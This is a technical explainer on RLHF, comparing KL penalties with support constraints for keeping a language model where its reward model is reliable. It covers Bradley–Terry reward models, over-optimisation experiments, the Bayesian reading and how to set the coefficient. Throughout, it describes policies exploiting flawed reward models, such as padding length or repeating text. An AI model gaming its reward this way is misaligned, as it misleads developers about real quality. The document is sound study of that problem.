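# KL penalties and support constraints: keeping a language model where its reward model can be trusted

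## Reward models, reference policies and the two constraints

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher under the reward model. These scores only approximate human judgement, and they are less accurate on text unlike the reward model's training data. Optimising heavily for the scores tends to move the language model towards such text. Developers therefore usually limit how far the language model can move from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. The standard limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A rival proposal lets the model shift probability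 freely among words that are plausible under the frozen copy, and penalises only the probability it gives to other words.

### From next tokens to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the ordinary setting, their probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its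 tokens, so the model also defines a distribution over responses, written π(y|x) for a response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is the policy.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally run reinforcement learning against the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the second, and 31,000 prompts for the third. The fine-tuned model from the first step is the starting point of the policy, and a frozen copy of it is the reference policy, π_ref.

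A reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a complete response. People supply no such numbers, only choices between two responses, and the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 bridges the gap. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

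When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If one response scores a point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Fitting minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response that people chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

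The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 means little by itself. The loss depends only on responses in the comparison set, so it does not directly constrain the scores that the fitted network gives to other text.

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy generates a response and the reward model scores it once, at the end. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in the early work, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy generates new responses and the cycle repeats, so the text being scored changes throughout training while the reward model stays fixed.

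### Where the scores hold and where they fail

A reward model interpolates between human judgements when it scores responses that resemble its training data, and extrapolates when it scores other responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, count extrapolation error among the main causes of failure in RLHF. They add that the problem gets worse during training, because overrated responses become more frequent and the share of text unfamiliar to the reward model grows.

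Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and its score keeps rising with length well past the point where more words help. They had seen the result in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. Lambert lists worse cases: repeated text, sudden switches of language and large numbers of special characters.

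Measuring the effect requires hundreds of thousands of ratings, and human labels are too expensive at that scale. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. Each smaller model serves as a proxy, and language model training uses only its score, the proxy reward, while the experimenters track both rewards.

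As training proceeded, the proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This last phase, when training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls, is called over-optimisation. Larger proxies and more comparisons made it milder. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

Under ordinary assumptions, random error in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, selecting for a high score selects partly for noise that happens to raise the score, so the gold reward is lower than the proxy reward suggests. But if quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a real gain in quality, and the gold reward would keep rising. Since it fell, either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism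 is at work. Gao and colleagues expect that the reward model's failure outside its training distribution is mostly responsible.

The set-up is artificial in ways its designers acknowledge. It leaves out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want. The proxy and gold models also share an architecture, and their errors may be correlated. If they are, human judgements might diverge from a proxy's scores sooner than the gold model's scores did.

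The responses on which a reward model's scores are reliable form its trust region, but the phrase already had another meaning in reinforcement learning. PPO estimates an improvement from responses that a slightly older version of the policy produced, and the estimate holds only while the new version resembles the old. So for each token PPO takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the objective gives no added benefit for moving it further away. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this ratio because it over-penalises changes to rare tokens and under-constrains large shifts in common ones, but the replacement it proposes is also meant to keep each update small.

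PPO's rule is better called a step-size limit, because it restricts how far each update can move the policy from its most recent version. Many small permitted steps can still take the policy far outside the region where the reward model is reliable. There is some overlap with the effect of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues note that a well-tuned PPO also slows the drift from the initial policy, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* said that for modest amounts of optimisation this can replace a KL penalty entirely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the KL penalty itself a trust-region penalty, although it is measured from a fixed reference policy.

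### A price on distance

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, for a given prompt, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over responses drawn from the policy. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

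KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, although practitioners often call it a "KL distance". If the reference is the three-token distribution above and the policy gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01, the divergence of policy from reference is 1.07 nats and that of reference from policy is 1.58 nats. RLHF uses the first order, which averages over the responses the policy writes. A response that the policy has stopped producing therefore contributes nothing, while one that is likely under the policy but unlikely under the reference contributes a great deal.

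The usual objective subtracts this quantity from the expected reward, at a price β per nat, the KL coefficient:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is the reference policy reweighted towards high-scoring responses. One can equally maximise the reward subject to a cap on the KL divergence from the reference policy.

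In practice the penalty falls on single tokens. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is a sum over them, and the reward credited at token t of a response with T tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

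where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before the t-th. A token that the policy has made more likely costs something, and one that it has made less likely earns a small rebate; on average the cost is never negative. The calculation needs only two numbers for each generated token, its log-probability under each model. As *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out, the token-level and response-level penalties are equivalent as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is the normal arrangement for language models.

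If the reference gave some response a probability of exactly zero, any policy that produced it would have an infinite divergence. Softmax never gives zero, because an exponential is always positive, so the penalty for any token is finite. If the reference gives a token one chance in a million, a policy that always produces it at that point adds 13.8 nats of divergence. Lambert reports, in *Lecture 10* of the course accompanying his book, that the open-source training code open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. At that value, the penalty is 0.69 points of reward. If the reward model overrates the resulting response by more than that, the penalty will not keep the policy from producing it.

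### A boundary on tokens

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives nonzero probability. A support constraint limits which tokens or responses a policy may produce, but not how it divides probability among them. A softmax model gives every token in its vocabulary nonzero probability, so restricting a policy to the support of a softmax reference model would exclude nothing. A usable constraint therefore needs a cut-off, such as allowing only the k most probable tokens or only the top-p nucleus, which is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.

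In the three-token example with p = 0.9, token a has probability 0.705, which is too low on its own. Adding b brings the total to 0.965, so the nucleus is a and b. With p = 0.7 the nucleus would be a alone, and with p = 0.99 it would include all three tokens. As Ji and colleagues observe, the nucleus grows where the model is uncertain and shrinks where it is confident, whereas a fixed k always keeps the same number of tokens.

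Engineers introduced the nucleus as a rule for generating text, in which they discard the tokens outside it, rescale the probabilities of the rest, and sample. A training constraint uses only the nucleus's boundary. It penalises the policy for probability placed outside the reference policy's nucleus and ignores the probability inside. With the nucleus drawn at p = 0.9, the following two invented policies show how differently the two measures can rank the same changes.

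| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token a | 0.705 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Token b | 0.259 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Token c (outside the nucleus) | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 1.07 nats | 0.11 nats |

Policy A has almost entirely replaced the reference's most likely token with its second most likely. Its KL divergence from the reference is nearly ten times that of Policy B, yet it produces c less often than the reference does. Policy B is close to the reference by KL divergence, but it more than quadruples the probability of c, the only token outside the nucleus.

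The boundary can also come from the reward model's own training responses, as it does in Dai and colleagues' work. They call the next-token distribution of these responses the behaviour policy, though "behaviour distribution", μ, is a less confusing name because nobody is training it. They define a token as supported if μ gives it a probability above zero. A softmax model of μ gives every token a probability above zero, so a working version uses a small threshold and treats any token below it as unsupported. The supported tokens under μ will roughly match a nucleus of the reference policy if the people or programs doing the comparing saw responses from something like the reference policy, but the two sets can differ if the responses came from other models.

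Researchers disagree about whether to penalise a policy's distance from the reference policy or restrict which outputs it may produce. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) says that optimisation without any constraint often ends in incoherent text, but that a KL penalty also limits how far the policy can improve. Dai and colleagues develop the second point, arguing that KL divergence carries no information about where the reward model is reliable. Movement within the reliable region is therefore penalised as much as equally large movement out of it, and a coefficient low enough to allow the first may allow the second. A support constraint avoids this problem only if it matches the reliable region, and it doesn't restrain the policy within the permitted set. Neither method corrects the reward model's scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret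 Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge" because it still maximises a faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. The same is true of restricting the policy to a nucleus. The paper also cites large training runs that succeeded with no KL penalty, including one in which fixed rules supplied the reward instead of a learned model, so a third position is to use neither constraint.

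## The case for a KL penalty

Without a constraint, the policy that maximises expected reward always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, because expected reward is an average, and any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces it. Training stops short of this extreme, but researchers have seen policies become repetitive, less varied and less fluent in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

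Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. But they argue that a model with a full distribution over answers has a usable measure of its own uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. A developer who values variety could add it to the reward, but would first have to define it. A KL penalty avoids that work by using the reference policy's mix of responses as the standard.

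### The optimal policy

To find the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for a single prompt x, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

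Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. When this expression replaces r in the objective, the reference policy cancels and two terms remain:

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

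Suppose the tokens a, b and c from the previous section are three complete responses, and the reward model scores a at 0 and b and c at 1 each.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.705 | 0.245 | below 0.001 |
| b | 1 | 0.259 | 0.665 | 0.881 |
| c | 1 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.119 |

Without a penalty, every split of probability between b and c would be equally good, including all of it on c. With a penalty, b stays 7.4 times as likely as c, as it was under the reference, however small β becomes. For any two responses, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward:

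$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the difference between two responses' scores is the odds that people prefer the first to the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the first response rather than the second by the odds that people prefer it. If people prefer the first response 73% of the time, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.05, the same preference raises them by a factor of nearly 500 million.

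How well the penalty protects against collapse therefore depends on how large the score differences are relative to β. If c scored 1.1 instead of 1, then at β = 0.05 it would be exactly as likely as b, because the extra 0.1 would offset its lower probability under the reference model. If c scored 1.5, it would have 99.97% of the probability. The optimum spreads over good responses only if their scores differ by little more than β, which is one reason results are sensitive to the coefficient.

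Any response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π\*, whatever its finite reward, because π\* multiplies the reference probability by a finite factor. A softmax reference never assigns exactly zero, so the exclusion is only approximate.

### The reference as a prior

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and normalises the result to give a posterior. Korbak and colleagues take the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. They assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a large enough constant from every score satisfies this assumption and leaves π\* unchanged.

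Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. One could sample from it without training by drawing a response from the reference policy, keeping it with probability exp(r), and otherwise drawing again. At β = 0.5 a response would have to pass this test twice in a row, and at β = 0.05 twenty times. With a small β, one judgement by the reward model therefore counts as many independent ones.

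On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of approximate inference called variational inference. A neural network can't usually represent the posterior exactly, so training minimises the KL divergence of the network's distribution from it. The penalty, which might otherwise look like a patch on reward maximisation, follows from this choice of target. Korbak and colleagues also credit the target for the method's success. They compare the method with Generative Distributional Control, which is not reinforcement learning but also trains a model towards a target distribution, minimising the KL divergence in the opposite order. It obtains comparable results, whereas reinforcement learning with no KL term degenerates.

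Choosing the target separately from the training method also allows other kinds of target. If a dialogue system must never swear, its designers can assign a likelihood of 0 to every response containing a curse and 1 to every other response. The posterior then excludes the forbidden responses and keeps the rest in the same proportions as in the reference model. A support constraint also excludes some responses entirely, but lets the reward determine the proportions of those that remain.

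The Bayesian argument takes the reward model as given, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward model overrates a response, the posterior is a correct update on false evidence. The prior limits the damage, because a response that was improbable under it needs a larger error to become common. But the derivation doesn't show that a reward model's errors are worse on text far from the reference, or that KL divergence is a good measure of that distance. Evidence for both claims has to come from experiments.

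### Gold reward as KL divergence grows

The experiments of Gao and colleagues in 2022 established KL divergence from the initial policy as the usual measure of how much a policy has been optimised. They measured reward with a gold model and its smaller proxies. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human-written answers, then optimised it against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The PPO runs set the KL coefficient to zero, except for those that tested the penalty. Most of the curves that people cite in support of limiting KL divergence therefore come from runs without a KL penalty.

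They shifted the scores so that the initial policy had an average reward of zero, and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants α and γ take different values for each method and each reward model (Gao and colleagues write γ as β). The first term makes the gold reward rise in proportion to d, and the second eventually pulls it down. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1), and the whole gain is gone once d is e times as large, when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With best-of-n, the gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

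Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several forms, and it cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. In that formula, a single α worked for reward models of every size, while γ fell steadily as the reward model grew, consistent with the milder over-optimisation of larger reward models. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence. This suggests that a limit found on a small policy might carry over to a larger one, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

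The same shape appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

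Korbak and colleagues had listed the square-root relationship among the things their theory did not explain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the rise from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A general inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can change when one distribution replaces another at a KL divergence of K. In this model it becomes, for every positive t,

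$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy 2 nats from the reference can gain at most two standard deviations of reward, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats. With the signs reversed, the same inequality limits how far the gold reward can fall, which is perhaps the best theoretical argument for a cap on KL divergence. Both limits assume that rewards are normally distributed and would not hold for heavy-tailed rewards.

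Aouad and colleagues add a second ceiling on the gain, set by the number of comparisons in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their model these carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. The independence assumption is strong, because real reward models do generalise to responses outside the comparisons, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The theory also predicts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which requires a proxy with kinds of error that this model leaves out.

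To test the dependence on data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and either selected among them by best-of-n or reweighted them by the exponential of the proxy reward divided by β, which approximates π\* directly. The highest gold reward grew like the square root of log M under both methods. For the smallest proxy, with best-of-n and error-free labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fit slightly better. They trained no policy, so the experiment tests the ideal optimum but not whether reinforcement learning reaches it.

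KL divergence is less useful for comparing training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to reach over-optimisation. They also note that a policy can change in ways that add KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A KL budget in nats is therefore meaningful only for a particular training method.

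### A penalty or an early stop

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The curve of gold reward against KL divergence was the same for every coefficient. A larger coefficient made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but an unpenalised run had the same gold reward when it reached that divergence, so the penalty's effect on gold reward was like that of early stopping.

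This weakens the case for the penalty. The overlapping curves are consistent with the claim that a policy should stay within some KL divergence of the reference, but they don't support the claim that the penalty finds a better policy at a given divergence. The formula for π\* seems to imply the second claim, since no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher expected proxy reward than π\*. The penalised runs did reach higher proxy rewards for the KL divergence they used, but their gold reward was no higher. Because the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other runs.

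The penalty's remaining advantage is mostly convenience, since training settles by itself and developers don't have to choose when to stop it. They still have to choose β, though, and an unsuitable value leaves the policy short of the peak or takes it past.

The result comes from one set-up, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's step-size limit slowed the drift even in the runs without a penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

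Researchers also disagree about how far the Bayesian reading applies. Gao and colleagues thought it could apply to their unpenalised runs, because varying the penalty and varying the stopping point had the same effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the reading for an explicit penalty, but doubts that the mathematical result covers early stopping or PPO's step-size limit. It adds that results about where training would converge only suggest what happens in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the Bayesian reading concerns a policy's distribution over responses, and two policies with equal gold rewards at equal KL divergence may have different distributions.

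### Removing the reference

The KL penalty combines two incentives, which become visible when the logarithm of the ratio is split:

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathcal{H}(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is a bonus for entropy 𝓗, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The second rewards text that is likely under the reference. Developers who wanted only variety could keep the entropy bonus and drop the reference model, an approach called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the reward divided by the entropy coefficient, without the reference probability as a factor. In Bayesian terms, the prior is uniform over all strings of tokens, so a fluent summary starts out no more probable than any particular string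 of gibberish.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested an entropy bonus on summarisation, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They divided the bonus by the length of the response, because a policy could otherwise increase it by writing longer responses. They tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries. The runs with a KL penalty used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every model.

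| Term added to the reward | Model | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | All three | 10⁻⁶ | Stable |
| Entropy bonus | 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised |
| Entropy bonus | 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, better than the starting model |
| Entropy bonus | 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Over-optimised, no better than the starting model |
| Entropy bonus | 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised |
| Entropy bonus | 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

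The entropy bonus helped little even in the 1B model's successful runs, because a coefficient of zero did about as well. The low learning rate was apparently enough. The bonus shrank during training in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a restoring force. As a policy drifts away from the reference, the KL term grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy towards a fixed point, and it increases whenever the policy makes its own responses less probable. Consistent with this account, the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy stayed bounded with a KL penalty and kept increasing with an entropy bonus. Tightening PPO's step-size limit from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stabilise the 2.8B model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that the policy earned reward for lower entropy, didn't either, although it did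 stabilise the 1B model at the higher learning rate.

These experiments are good evidence that an entropy bonus cannot replace a reference model in this kind of training. They are weaker evidence for the KL penalty itself, because a penalty on tokens outside the reference's nucleus also uses a reference model, and Çağatan and Akgün did not test one. The two terms they compared also differed in strength. On a summary of 53 tokens, the longest allowed, even the largest entropy coefficient amounts to less than 0.01 points of reward per nat of log-probability, against 0.05 for the KL penalty. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may partly explain why the 2.8B model failed at a learning rate where the smaller and larger models both remained stable.

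## Why the KL coefficient is hard to set

Çağatan and Akgün kept all three of their models stable with β = 0.05, but *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* uses 0.0001 for one of its tasks, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests values up to 1. The same coefficient can produce a strong penalty in one run, a weak one in another, and none at all in some training code.

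### Points of reward per nat

The KL coefficient β converts nats into points of reward, but a point does not represent a fixed amount of quality. The optimal policy depends on the reward r only through r/β, so switching to a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out in effect halves β.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead in reward predicts a 73% preference, but the model doesn't fix how far apart the scores will be. On pairs where labellers never disagree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so longer training can spread the scores further apart. Designers choose the scale of rule-based rewards. For example, the code reward in the online refiner paper runs from −1 for a syntax error to 1 for a program that passes every test.

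Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by 2 points. Under the optimal policy, the odds in favour of the overrated response are exp(2/β) to 1, or about 7 to 1 at β = 1. Dividing β by ten raises the odds to the tenth power, so at β = 0.1 they are about 490 million to 1.

If an overrated response has a low probability under the reference, β must fall further before the response becomes likely, but the change is then more abrupt. If the overrated response starts out a million times less likely than the other response, it has 2% of the probability at β = 0.2 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. Doubling the reward model's scores while keeping β at 0.2 would produce the same jump.

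Some algorithms remove the reward's scale by normalising the scores. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained a Norwegian chat model with another language model as the judge. They drew eight responses to each prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every score by ten then changes nothing. But because each prompt has its own standard deviation, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, measured in the judge's original points, is β times that prompt's standard deviation. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and those for another have 0.1, the second prompt's effective coefficient is a tenth of the first's. The penalty is therefore weakest for prompts whose responses get nearly equal scores, where the differences are most likely to be noise.

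### Long and short responses

The KL penalty adds up over the tokens of a response, whereas the reward model scores the response once, whatever its length.

Suppose a change of style adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence per token. This adds up to 0.2 nats for a 20-token answer and 5 nats for a 500-token answer, so at β = 0.05 the penalties are 0.01 and 0.25 points of reward. If the reward model gives the new style an extra 0.1 points, the change raises the reward after the penalty for the short answer but lowers it for the long one. The summaries in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments had at most 53 tokens, while Shah and colleagues allowed 1,024 for a mathematics solution. At the same KL divergence per token, the penalty for the longest solution is about 19 times the penalty for the longest summary.

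Dividing the penalty by the number of tokens would correct this case but make others worse. A policy may depart from the reference in a single token, such as the one that determines whether it answers or refuses, and then continue much as the reference would. Averaged over 500 tokens, the penalty for that departure would be almost zero. The division also changes the objective, so the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies.

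Codebases also differ in how they normalize the reward and KL terms. Samuel and colleagues divide the reward term by the total length of all the responses to a prompt, but their formula for the KL term sums over tokens without dividing, so the balance between the two terms shifts as responses get longer, even if β is fixed.

### How much divergence a run can afford

A developer who has settled the units still needs to know how far the policy should move from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes reached their best gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, but that larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. The best KL divergence seems to vary more between tasks than between policy sizes. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations.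 Their held-out measure of quality rose and then fell before the KL divergence reached 2.

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers is different because there is no learned reward model to over-optimise. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on such problems with coefficients from 0.05 to 1, smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy. But in asynchronous training, where the responses come from a version of the policy several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a β of 0.005 stabilised them. The right coefficient can therefore depend on whether training is asynchronous.

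The *Online Refiner* paper tuned the KL coefficient β for the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. The final values were 0.01 for dialogue, scored by a learned reward model, and 0.0001 for programming, scored by tests. We can't attribute this hundredfold difference to the task alone, because the reward scale, batch size and number of passes over the data also differed. A search over β finds a value for one combination of these factors, and changing any of them can make that value wrong.

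### Useful departures cost as much as harmful ones

Suppose people prefer answers that state their conclusion first. The reference policy writes such answers 1% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores them one point higher. The table compares this improvement with the error above, where a response starts out a million times less likely than its alternative and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. Each column models a choice between two responses.

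| β | Probability of the overrated response | Probability of the improved answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

At β = 1 the penalty blocks the error and nearly all of the improvement, and at β = 0.1 it lets both through. The compromise at β = 0.2 works only because the reference produced the error much less often than the improvement. If the reference had produced the overrated response 1% of the time, as it did the improved one, every value of β would have favoured the error because its score is higher.

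These numbers illustrate Dai and colleagues' complaint. Tuning β can find the best compromise, but it can't distinguish good departures from bad ones when the reference model gives them similar probabilities.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The calculations so far assume that the training code applies the penalty as the formula defines it. An exact computation would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to write. Write ρ for the likelihood ratio of one such token. Three estimators are common, and practitioners know them by the labels K1, K2 and K3:

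$$K_1 = \log\rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \log\rho + \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

For Policy A from the opening section, where the reference gives the tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the estimators return these values:

| Token drawn | Probability under the policy | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | −2.65 | 3.50 | 10.46 |
| b | 0.94 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
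| c | 0.01 | −1.26 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Average | | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.07 |

The true divergence is 1.07 nats, which K1 and K3 match on average and K2 misses slightly. K3 is popular because it adds a term that averages zero and usually cancels some of the noise. This works when the policy and the reference are close. Here they are far enough apart that K3 is noisier than K1, with a standard deviation of 2.2 against 0.9, because the policy still occasionally generates a token that is 14 times as likely under the reference.

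Samuel and colleagues avoid the choice by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position. Both models have already computed a probability for every token, so the sum adds negligible computation. At this position, the estimate would be 1.07 whichever token the policy sampled.

### An accurate estimate with the wrong gradient

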